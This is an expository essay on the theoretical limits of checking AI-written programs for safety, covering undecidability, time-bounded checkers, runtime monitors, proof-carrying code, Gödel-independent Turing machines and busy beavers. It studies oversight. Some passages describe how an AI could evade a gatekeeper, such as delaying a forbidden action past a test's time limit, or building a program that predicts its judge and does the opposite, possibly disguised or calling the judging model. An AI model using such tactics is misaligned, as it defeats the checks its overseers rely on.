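
Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can reach the same verdict faster for every program by reading its code. Suppose a checker D is always right, and a program d_T runs D on d_T's own code with the limit T. If D returns "permitted", d_T opens the safe, and if D returns "forbidden", d_T stops without doing anything. Either verdict is wrong if it leaves d_T enough time to act. D can therefore be right only if it takes so long that d_T reaches its limit before it can open the safe, in which case "permitted" is correct.

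Let t be D's running time on d_T. The exact bound is

> C · g(t + ℓ) ≥ T − C₀,

where g measures how much longer it takes to run D inside another program, ℓ is the length of D's input, and C and C₀ are constants. If g grows in proportion to its argument, as on a standard model of a computer, t must be at least a fixed fraction of T once T is large. Pérez-Acle describes this as spending essentially the whole budget, although the theorem allows the fraction to be small and to depend on the checker. It does exclude a running time that grows only with the length of the program and the number of digits in T. The length of d_T grows only with those digits, so a short program can force a very long check.

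A simulation tested eight gatekeepers at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran each program for the full T steps judged its own d_T correctly. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran programs for T/2 steps and one that looked for the forbidden operation in the code.

A similar argument shows that a checker that is always right about programs using up to m bits of memory must itself use more than m − c bits, for some constant c. Randomness does not remove the original undecidability either. If a gatekeeper that flips coins were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, a deterministic gatekeeper could compute the probability of each verdict and choose the one above 1/2. It would then be right on every program, which the undecidability result rules out.

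A neural network trained to classify code as safe or unsafe is a fast checker, so it must misclassify some program or leave it unclassified.

### Tests on 2.2 million random programs

The proofs rely on programs designed to defeat a particular gatekeeper. To find out how often ordinary programs cause problems for a gatekeeper, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs ran on a simple simulated machine whose instructions could copy, count, compare, jump, publish, return an answer or perform the forbidden action.

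The test ran a program for H steps, with H ranging from 4 to 4,096, and then gave a verdict. To determine the correct verdict independently, Pérez-Acle used only conclusive evidence, such as a program halting, returning to an earlier state, or containing no forbidden instruction. The error rates exclude programs whose correct verdict this evidence couldn't establish.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden action early. With H = 8, the test missed no unsafe programs of length 4, but it missed 30.2% of those of length 24. At length 24, it missed 2.9% with H = 16 and 0.2% with H = 32. Across all lengths, it missed two unsafe programs with H = 64 and none with H = 128 or more.

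Running the test for leaks longer did not stop it from wrongly rejecting some compliant programs. From H = 64 upward, it rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of them, depending on their length. It wrongly rejected 5,433 programs at H = 1,024 and 5,434 at H = 4,096. Each of these programs published the same endless repeating sequence under both secrets, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one sequence was longer than the other, so the program appeared to leak.

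Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The results support this for random programs with a known status, but leaving out the unsettled programs may have removed some of the hardest cases. An AI assistant also doesn't write code at random. To pass a test of H steps, it could write a program that counts down from d before opening the safe. On the simulated machine the safe opens at step 2d + 3, so the assistant would only need to choose d large enough that 2d + 3 exceeds H.

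### Admitting some safe programs

An overseer may not need a verdict on every program. Let P be the set of compliant programs and O the set of those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, perhaps because people depend on them. It is enough for the gatekeeper to admit some set A with

> O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Every obligatory program is then in A, and every program in A is compliant. By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some decidable A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may leave programs waiting forever, A need only be confirmable.

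The proof is short because the set of programs the gatekeeper admits is itself the required A. For example, O could be the set of all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. These programs are easy to identify from their text, and they satisfy all three requirements. The Linux verifier follows the same approach on a much larger scale.

If O contains every safe program, no suitable A exists. Making some requests optional doesn't necessarily help. Suppose users label each request "mandatory" or "optional", and any safe program may carry either label. The gatekeeper can ignore the optional requests, but the mandatory ones still include every safe program, so the problem is as hard as before.

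### Making the supplier find the proof

Even if a certificate exists, the gatekeeper may have to search for a very long time to find it. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), leaves this search to the program's supplier. The host, the computer that will run the program, defines a safety policy. An untrusted supplier must send the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host checks the proof quickly, without relying on cryptography or consulting anyone else.

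The host now checks a program together with a proof, and whether the proof is valid for that program is decidable. If the proof is missing or invalid, the host rejects the program without having to determine whether it is actually unsafe. The supplier may be malicious and may find the proof by any method, since an invalid proof fails the check.

Necula and Lee tried the method in 1996 on packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic to pass on. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language, and a prototype assembler produced versions with proofs attached. A program whose proof passed could run without further safety checks. The main practical difficulty was generating the proofs. An AI that writes programs could perhaps write the proofs too, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe systems relies on proofs attached in this way.

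A valid proof establishes only the formal statement it proves, which may differ from the intended one. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrated this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The statement required a subtraction to give 0, whereas the real conjecture requires two primes to add up to n. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even n from 6 upward. All six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement was true. In Necula's scheme the host sets the policy, so a supplier can't substitute a weaker one, but the host can still write the wrong policy by mistake.

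### Stopping an action as it happens

A gatekeeper can also run an unproved program under supervision. The computer scientist Fred Schneider, who helped define safety and liveness properties, analyzed monitors that check each action just before it takes effect and stop the program if the action would break a rule. Such a monitor doesn't have to predict what the program will do later. It could let the Goldbach program run for years and stop it only if the program was about to open the safe.

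Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, so they can't enforce the requirement that the system eventually answer. They also can't enforce the secrecy requirement in general, because a leak is a difference between two runs and the monitor observes only one. Monitors that can also add or suppress actions can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) also studies gatekeepers that rewrite a program before running it, for example by inserting a check before each sensitive action. According to Pérez-Acle's summary, analyzing code in advance can enforce only decidable requirements, while a monitor can enforce only requirements whose violations are confirmable. "Never open the safe" is undecidable but has confirmable violations, so a monitor can enforce it exactly and an advance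 check cannot.

The monitor has to recognize the forbidden action, which is easy if the action is opening a safe but much harder if it is harming a person. Stopping a program halfway can also cause damage, for instance if it has taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another.

### The cost of refusal

A gatekeeper that rejects every unproved program also rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured how many for very simple rules, using finite machines small enough to classify exactly. One rule admitted a machine only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it rejected 28.1% of the safe machines with three states and 52.7% of those with five. A similar rule for leaks, which admitted only machines that published nothing, rejected 64.7% of the compliant machines with three states and 89.1% of those with five.

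These figures reflect how crude the rules are, since such machines can be classified exactly. More elaborate methods did better on the 483,641 programs with at most four instructions. They reached a verdict on the forbidden action for 98.2% of them and were never wrong. For leaks, they reached a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose correct status was known.

If the forbidden action is a recognizable instruction, the gatekeeper can replace every such instruction with an instruction to stop, rather than refuse the program. A safe program never reaches those instructions, so it behaves as before, and the gatekeeper can now tell from its text that it is safe. This works for the Goldbach program whether or not the conjecture is true. No equally harmless change can guarantee that a program eventually answers. A gatekeeper could insert a default answer after a fixed time, but that would cut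 off slow programs that would have answered correctly.

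## A program that consults its overseer and does the opposite

Pérez-Acle's program q opens the safe if it finds a certificate of its own safety. Fred Cohen had already used a similar program in the 1980s to prove that no detector can recognize every computer virus.

### The contradictory virus

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose a detector D correctly determines whether any given program is a virus. Cohen's "contradictory virus" runs D on its own code, then infects another program if D outputs "not a virus" and infects nothing if D outputs "virus". D is wrong either way, so no such detector exists.

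Cohen used the same method to show that no program can always determine whether two versions of a virus do the same thing. If such a program existed, two versions that differ in only one line could each run it on the pair. If it reported that they were equivalent, one version would print 1 and the other 0. If it reported that they were different, neither would print anything, so they would behave alike.

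Neither result rules out stopping a particular virus. One of Cohen's example viruses marks infected files with 1234567 in the first line, so a computer can stop it by refusing to run files that begin that way. An attacker who knows about this defense can get around it by changing the marker to 123456.

A perfect virus detector is impossible even if virus writers can't obtain a copy of it. Evans proves this in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, using the construction that Alfonseca and colleagues later applied to detecting harm. The suspicious program runs another program and then infects a file, so it doesn't need to contain the detector.

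Most of the deductive impossibility results that Brcic and Yampolskiy survey rest on diagonalization. A more recent one compares AI with human reasoning.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. Their system, A, receives an instance of a task and either answers or abstains.

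System A is accurate if every answer it gives is correct, however often it abstains. A group trusts system A if every member assumes it is accurate. They may assume this because of a proof, test results or a mistake, so people can trust an inaccurate system or distrust an accurate one. System A reasons at human level if it can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. If the system is randomized, it only needs some probability above zero of solving each one. Even one such instance that it can never solve disqualifies it.

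An earlier version of the paper used "safe" to mean accurate and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean human-level reasoning. "Safe" here means only that the system makes no false claims, so a system that gave correct instructions for building a weapon would count as safe.

### A program that loops if approved

The first task is to determine whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. Assume for now that A always finishes and uses no randomness. Consider this program, G:

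> Run A on the code of G. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever. Otherwise, return 0.

1. If A outputs "well-behaved", G loops forever, so A has made a false claim.
2. If A is accurate, it therefore does not output "well-behaved".
3. G then returns 0 whatever its input, so it is well-behaved.
4. The output "not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to abstain.

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and conclude that G is well-behaved. A can't give that answer, so it does not reason at human level.

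If A sometimes runs forever, G might wait forever for a verdict, and the third step fails. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof avoids this with a program that never runs A. Call it K. Its input is a pair (P, T), where P is a program and T is supposed to be a trace, a complete step-by-step record of A's run on P. K works as follows:

1. Check that every step in T is one that A could take when run on P. If not, stop.
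2. If T ends with the verdict "well-behaved", and P accepts inputs of this kind, run P on (P, T). Return the word "Not" followed by P's output.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

If A is accurate, K always halts, because checking a finite record takes finite time and K runs P only when A has concluded that P halts on every input.

Suppose that some trace T* ends with A's verdict that K itself is well-behaved. On the input (K, T*), K would have to return "Not" followed by its own output on that same input, which is impossible. K instead calls itself forever and never returns, so the verdict is false and an accurate A never gives it.

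Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step without the condition that A is accurate, as a proof that A can never output "well-behaved" for K. An inaccurate A can give that output, and K then runs forever on one input. The theorem still holds because it assumes that A is accurate.

The construction also covers randomized systems. If A had any chance of approving K, some trace would record that approval, and K would run forever on that trace.

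### Plans, graphs and probabilities

The task in a planning problem is to find a sequence of moves from a start state to a goal, or to prove that none exists. Any computation can be written as such a problem, where the states are the program's configurations, the only move is to execute the next instruction, and the goal is to halt. Panigrahy and Sharan use a program that halts only if A outputs that it does not halt. If A is accurate, the program runs forever and the goal is unreachable. People who trust A can prove this in a few lines, but A can't report it. The proof works even if A sometimes runs forever, since the program then runs forever too.

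A similar result holds for finite graphs, where the task is to determine whether a path leads from one point to another, given a program that lists each point's neighbors. For every size T, there is a graph on which an accurate A must abstain if it runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a constant. Yet a proof of constant length, using the premise that A is accurate, shows that no path exists. This is close to Pérez-Acle's result about checkers with a time limit. An A with more time could explore the graph.

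In the extension most relevant to an overseer, Panigrahy and Sharan call a program harmless if it never enters certain states defined in advance as harmful. Suppose an overseer A always finishes and never enters those states itself. A program can then run A on its own code, enter a harmful state if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise do nothing harmful. An accurate A can't certify this program, even though the program is harmless.

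Probabilistic answers don't avoid the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan call A calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's real chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same applies to "does not halt". They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code many times to estimate whether p is above or below one half. It then does the opposite:

- If p is above one half, the program loops forever with probability at least 0.99.
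- If p is below one half, it halts with probability at least 0.99.
- If p is exactly one half, the estimation itself goes on forever with probability at least 0.9.

A is badly calibrated in each case unless p is zero. If A is calibrated, it therefore never outputs "halts", although the program almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always abstain, which is slightly too strong. With a tolerance of 0.25, A could output "does not halt" a fifth of the time and still count as calibrated.

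### Giving the system the same premise

All these proofs use a premise that A doesn't have. Without it, people can prove only that if A is accurate, G halts, and nothing prevents A from proving that too. To conclude that G halts, people have to assume that A is accurate, and if that assumption is wrong, their conclusion may be wrong too. For example, if A mistakenly approves G, then G loops forever, and everyone who trusted A has reached a false conclusion.

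The comparison would be fairer if the system also had the premise that A is accurate. One way is to build a new system, A′, that takes this premise as an axiom. In the simplest case, A′ outputs "well-behaved" for G and copies A on everything else. If A is accurate, so is A′, and A′ gives the correct verdict on G. This works because G runs A, not A′, so the new verdict does not change what G does.

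But A′ has to abstain on a new program, G′, which runs A′ and loops if A′ approves G′. Pérez-Acle's enlarged rulebook likewise omits a new safe program. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to argue that extending the system only moves the problem to another program. Still, people who trust A don't need a new assumption for each extension, because the accuracy of A′ follows from the accuracy of A. In Gumbau Mezquita's tower of supervisors, by contrast, each level needs a separate check.

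The other way is to modify A so that it assumes its own accuracy and acts on whatever it can prove. The modified A goes through the four steps above, concludes that G halts, and outputs "well-behaved". G, which runs the modified A, then loops forever. A's output is wrong, so assuming its own accuracy has made A inaccurate. People can assume that A is accurate without making it inaccurate only because G doesn't depend on what they conclude.

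A system therefore doesn't need greater intelligence to solve G. A program of a few lines can do it by outputting "well-behaved" for G and abstaining on everything else. The same trick works against people. Suppose a program sends its own code to a mathematician, loops forever if she certifies that it halts, and halts otherwise. If she always replies and never certifies anything false, she has to decline. A colleague or an AI system that assumes both of these things about her can prove that the program halts.

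The theorem is correct, but its third property is so strict that an accurate and trusted human expert would lack it too. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that A could still solve a vast number of interesting instances.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas drew a much stronger conclusion, that the human mind is not a machine. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent machine that proves enough arithmetic has a "Gödel sentence", a true statement that it can't prove. Lucas argued that a human can see that the sentence is true. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in 1989 and 1994.

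The most important of the many objections described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* is that the argument guarantees the truth of the Gödel sentence only if the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be Lucas's own mind, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent, and it is doubtful that anyone can know this. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. But people can take years to notice a mistake. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colors are enough for any map, and nobody refuted it until 1890.

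C. H. Whiteley turned the argument against Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true and he can't assert it, although other people can. In his 1994 version, Penrose assumes that he knows his own reasoning is sound. David Chalmers considered this assumption the weakest step and argued that it leads to a contradiction, much as A's assumption about its own accuracy does. Krajewski (2020) also rejects the argument in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, holding that Gödel's theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine.

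Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the main objection by explicitly assuming accuracy. Their theorem covers a system that is accurate and people who assume that it is, and those people don't need to know anything about their own minds. The tradeoff is a much weaker conclusion, which separates one system from people who reason about it from outside but leaves open whether those people are machines.

### When a program can contradict its judge

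The practical question for an overseer is whether an AI could actually write and use such a program. Philosophers have discussed a similar contest between people. Michael Scriven argued that in certain situations nobody can predict, even in principle, what a person will do. *Scriven on human unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson 2009, first published in 1966) examines the case of an "avoider" who duplicates the predictor's calculation and then does something else. This works only if the avoider can finish the duplication. A program like G likewise needs the judge's code, or some other way to predict the judge's verdict, and enough time to use it.

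Keeping the judge secret therefore makes a deliberate contradiction harder. Paul Benacerraf similarly argued against Lucas that a mind might be a machine too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. But Evans's proof shows that secrecy doesn't make a judge complete. Secrecy also may not last, because an AI that can submit many programs and see the verdicts may learn to predict them. If the judge is a copy of the model that wrote the program, the program may be able to call the same model. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that such calls may be plausible for general-purpose systems.

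Randomness helps only a little. If the judge uses coin flips hidden from the program, the program can't predict a particular verdict, but it can still run the judge repeatedly and do the opposite of the more likely verdict. A judge that always answers yes or no will then be wrong about this program about half the time or more. An accurate judge that is allowed to abstain will always abstain on this program.

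A strict time limit on the program protects a slow judge, as in Pérez-Acle's result about checkers. Without a limit, the program can wait for the verdict. Cohen proposed using such a limit against an attack Ken Thompson had described, in which a compiler recognizes the login program and secretly inserts a backdoor for the compiler's author. Cohen's defense was to write a login program so different from the original that the compiler couldn't recognize it in the time available.

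How the program learns the verdict also matters. G computes the verdict from its own code, so if the judge abstains, G is harmless. If a program instead receives the verdict in a message and does harm when the message is "approved", a judge that considers every possible message will find one that leads to harm and can correctly classify the program as unsafe.

The simplest response to G is to refuse it. An overseer that refuses every program it hasn't proved safe doesn't need to recognize programs like G. Recognizing all of them is impossible, because an AI could disguise its copy of the judge, and by Cohen's second result no program can always tell whether two programs are equivalent. G remains harmless because the overseer refused it, and refusing it loses little, since G does nothing useful. Refusing a useful program that happened to contain a similar self-reference would lose more, but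 its developer could remove the call to the judge and submit it again.

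## A small program that ZFC cannot prove runs forever

Which safe program Pérez-Acle's rulebook omits depends on the rulebook. For ZFC, the proof system that underlies most of modern mathematics, people have written out such a program in full, and it is surprisingly small.

That proof system is ZFC, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Nearly all of ordinary mathematics follows from its short list of axioms about sets. A program can check ZFC proofs, so an overseer could use ZFC as its standard of evidence. Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 limit what ZFC can prove.

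### Gödel's theorems as facts about programs

Both theorems apply to any consistent proof system that can express enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that every such system has a statement it can neither prove nor refute. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

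Gödel's proof encodes statements as numbers. For systems like ZFC that can easily describe programs, defuse.ca's *A Simple Proof of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Using Turing Machines* (2024) gives a shorter argument. Let T be the system, and let S be a program that searches through all proofs in T and halts if it finds one showing that S never halts.

1. If T proves that S never halts, S eventually finds the proof and halts.
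2. A run that halts is finite, so one can copy it out, step by step, as a proof in T that S halts. T then proves both that S halts and that it doesn't, so T is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if T is consistent, S runs forever and T can't prove it. This is the core of the first theorem.
4. The reasoning so far is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves the statement "if T is consistent, S never halts".
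5. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove that S never halts, and by the first two steps it would be inconsistent. This is the second theorem.

T could be consistent and still prove the false statement that S halts, so ruling this out requires a stronger assumption than consistency. As an appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C∗-algebras* (2018) explains, the axioms of T may be compatible with "nonstandard" numbers, larger than every ordinary number, and T may prove only that S halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

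Proofs that something never happens are more reliable than proofs that something eventually happens. Suppose that T is consistent and proves that a program never deletes the log. If the program did delete the log at some step, the run up to that step would give a proof in T that it does, and T would be inconsistent. So an overseer who wants only safety properties needs to believe that T is consistent, but not that its axioms are true. Consistency is not enough for a liveness property, such as "the program eventually answers".

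### From 7,910 states to 215

Let Z be a program that lists all ZFC proofs and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so Z halts exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, Z runs forever, but ZFC can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency. A version that deletes the log where Z would halt is then safe, but an overseer relying on ZFC can never approve it. Unlike S, Z doesn't refer to itself and only searches for a counterexample, as the Goldbach program does.

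To measure how small Z can be, researchers write it as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The machines here use only 0 and 1. At each step the machine is in one of a fixed number of states, and its program is a table with two entries per state, one for each symbol it might read. Each entry either gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, or halts the machine.

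Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit example, a Turing machine with 7,910 states. It tests a statement about graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman says is equivalent to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. They wrote the test in a special programming language and compiled it to a machine of about 400,000 states. They then shrank the machine by having it write a compact program onto its own tape and interpret it.

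Stefan O'Rear soon reduced the number to 1,919 and then 748 with machines that search directly for a contradiction, which removed the dependence on Friedman's result. Johannes Riebel's bachelor's thesis brought it down to 745 in 2023, and Andrew Wade reached 432 in August 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four more records within eleven days in October 2026. The current record, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, has 215 states, so its program is a table of 430 entries.

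Much of the saving comes from searching for a contradiction in a simpler theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is. O'Rear's machine, for example, leaves out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which forbids sets that contain themselves. Dropping these axioms is safe because, as the researchers Ligocki and House explain, one can still define a part of the universe of sets in which they hold. Restricting every statement in a ZFC proof to that part turns a contradiction in ZFC into a contradiction in the smaller theory. The 230-state machine that held the record for two days uses a theory that appears to need only one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon.

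Ligocki warned that the machines down to 432 states could contain minor bugs because nobody had formally verified them. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states come with proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Researchers wrote all three proofs with the help of AI models, and also used ChatGPT to find the first two machines.

### Busy beavers

These machines also limit what ZFC can prove about the busy beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine takes before halting, if it starts on a tape of zeros. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

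No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, since an n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never halt.

The same observation shows why ZFC can't determine BB(215), assuming that ZFC is consistent. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(215) = k for some k. One could then write out the first k steps of the 215-state machine as a ZFC proof that it doesn't halt within k steps. Together, the two proofs would show that the machine never halts, and so that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove if it is consistent. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* generalizes this argument to show that any sound theory with checkable proofs determines only finitely many busy beaver numbers.

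BB(215) is still a definite number, because each of the finitely many 215-state machines either halts or doesn't. ZFC can prove that the slowest machine to halt does so after exactly that many steps, by following its run. But it can't prove that all the machines still running after that many steps will run forever.

For the early terms of the sequence, proof has been more successful than one might expect. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. As Aaronson describes it, the machine starts from x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with (5x + 18)/3 if x is a multiple of 3 and with (5x + 22)/3 if x leaves remainder 1. It halts when x leaves remainder 2, which happens after fourteen replacements, when x is 12,284. Proving that no five-state machine halts later required showing that every one still running after 47,176,870 steps never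 halts.

In 2024 an online collaboration determined the fifth busy beaver value, the first new one in over 40 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Coq proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The proof does not need to check all of the roughly 17 trillion possible five-state tables, because many differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never uses. Marcelo Fornet and others finished translating the proof into Lean in July 2026, with help from Claude, according to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin.

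Coq is in some respects stronger than ZFC, but everything the proof uses can be formalized in ZFC. The first busy beaver number that ZFC can't determine is therefore between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZFC already can't determine BB(20).

### The six-state case

BB(6) was still unknown in late November 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound from June 2025 that is too large for ordinary notation, but it can be described using three towers of powers, each of the form 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 and so on. The first tower has eight tens. The value of the first is the number of tens in the second, and the value of the second is the number of tens in the third. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

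Even a small program can be hard to analyze. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, like heads and tails in a series of coin flips, Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But nobody has proved this, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1.

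The number of undecided six-state machines fell below 1,000 in August 2026, after researchers settled 65 that month, BusyBeaverWiki reported. Progress sped up in September, largely because of AI solvers. None of this shows whether ZFC can settle Antihydra. The five-state problem also had machines that were hard to settle, 25 of them in 2020, and researchers eventually found proofs for all of them.

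### Adding an axiom

If ZFC can't prove that Z runs forever, an overseer could add "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom. The stronger theory proves in a few lines that Z runs forever. But by Gödel's second theorem the stronger theory, like Pérez-Acle's enlarged rulebook, leaves a new program unsettled: the search for contradictions in the stronger theory itself. (Löb's theorem extends the limit from a system's consistency to its trust in its own individual proofs.)

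In February 2026, House built a 372-state machine that searches for a contradiction in a theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this machine runs forever, but ZFC can, because it proves that there is a set in which all the axioms of House's theory hold. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that in November an online contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative set theory. ZFC proves New Foundations consistent, so it can also prove that this machine runs forever, and the machine is therefore not a new record for the smallest one whose behavior ZFC can't settle.

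Set theorists often extend ZFC with large-cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. With one such axiom, about "subtle cardinals", they can prove that ZFC is consistent and therefore that the 215-state machine runs forever. House has also built a 493-state machine whose behavior ZFC can't settle even with this axiom.

A true busy beaver value would also serve as an axiom. Adding the correct value of BB(215) to Peano arithmetic would let us prove ZFC consistent by checking that the 215-state machine is still running after that many steps. But Aaronson points out that even if some large-cardinal axiom settles each busy beaver number, no systematic method can find the right axioms, because such a method would make the busy beaver function computable.

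Each new axiom also adds to the trusted base. If it contradicts the others, the theory proves that every program is safe, including those that delete the log. A false axiom that causes no contradiction does less damage. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The resulting theory wrongly proves that Z halts, but it never wrongly proves that a program runs forever.

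### Programs that nobody built to encode consistency

We know that ZFC cannot prove the 215-state machine runs forever because that statement is equivalent to ZFC's consistency. To reach the same conclusion about an AI system, someone would have to find a comparable connection, for instance by showing that the system's safety implies ZFC's consistency. Chaitin's theorem gives another source of unprovable statements, about the lengths of shortest programs. The lack of a known proof is only weak evidence that no proof exists. In 2020 Aaronson described a 744-state machine that halts exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false. Nobody has proved that this machine runs forever, but a proof in ZFC may still exist. Size is also a poor guide, because some machines with far more than 215 states can easily be proved to run forever.

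A theory can also fail to prove how a more natural program behaves. Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero, though they can grow enormously first. A program that follows such a sequence until it reaches zero therefore halts for every starting number. The program has no obvious connection to logic, yet Peano arithmetic can't prove that it always halts. ZFC can, so an overseer who meets this kind of program may only need a stronger theory. It is less clear whether there are equally natural programs whose behavior ZFC can't prove. Friedman has looked for simple combinatorial statements that ZFC can't prove, and the graph statement behind the 7,910-state machine came from that work.

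Even if Aaronson's conjecture about BB(20) is correct, we can conclude little from it about a typical program. There are about 10⁷⁶ machines with 20 states, and a single one whose halting ZFC can't settle would be enough to prevent ZFC from determining the value of BB(20). An AI system's developers usually had some reason to expect it to work, and that reason may be the beginning of a proof.

A time limit removes this kind of unprovability, just as it removes undecidability. If the 215-state machine must stop after a trillion steps, ZFC can prove whether it finds a contradiction by then. A complete record of the run is such a proof, but it is at least as long as the run.

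## The NIST theorem about guardrails

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every malicious prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to keep a system from producing content such as malware or instructions for making biological weapons. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem about the lengths of computer programs. Chaitin's theorem is correct, but the conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it.

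### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A string of a billion ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity* (Chaitin, 1974) explains that the program needs a fixed number of bits for the loop and about log₂ n more to specify n, the number of ones. For a billion ones, that is about 30 bits plus the loop. The choice of programming language changes a string's complexity by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

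A string's complexity is never much greater than its length, since a program can contain the string and print it. Most strings come close to this maximum. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has complexity below n − k. For a string generated by coin tosses, the chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter can print it is less than one in a million.

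If a string x has complexity K(x) of at most n bits, a search can confirm this by running all programs of up to n bits in parallel until one outputs x and halts. Proving that K(x) > n is much harder, because it requires showing that each of those programs either outputs something else or runs forever. Chaitin recalls a course at Columbia University in which the students competed to write the shortest program for each exercise. Even when nobody could improve on the best program, they had no idea how to prove that it was the shortest.

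### Chaitin's theorem

For every sound proof system T that can express such claims, there is a number L such that T can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, models the proof on Berry's paradox. Consider the smallest positive integer that no English phrase of fewer than a billion characters can define. The previous sentence has just defined it in far fewer. The paradox relies on a vague notion of definition, which Chaitin replaces with the exact notion of a program's output. (An earlier note by Chaitin measured complexity by the number of states a Turing machine needs to produce a string, much as busy beaver researchers measure the size of a machine.)

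Suppose T can prove that a particular string has complexity greater than one billion. We can then write a program that goes through all the proofs in T, stops at the first one whose conclusion has the form "K(x) > 1,000,000,000", and outputs x. If the proof checker and search routine take up a million bits and the number one billion takes 30 more, the whole program is 1,000,030 bits long.

This program outputs a string that, according to the proof, no program of up to a billion bits can output. The proof's conclusion is therefore false, which is impossible if T is sound. So T has no such proof, and the search never ends. (It is enough for T to be consistent, because T could also prove the opposite conclusion by following the program's run.)

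The unprovable statements are common. If someone tosses a coin two billion times and records the results as zeros and ones, the string almost certainly has complexity greater than a billion, but T can't prove this.

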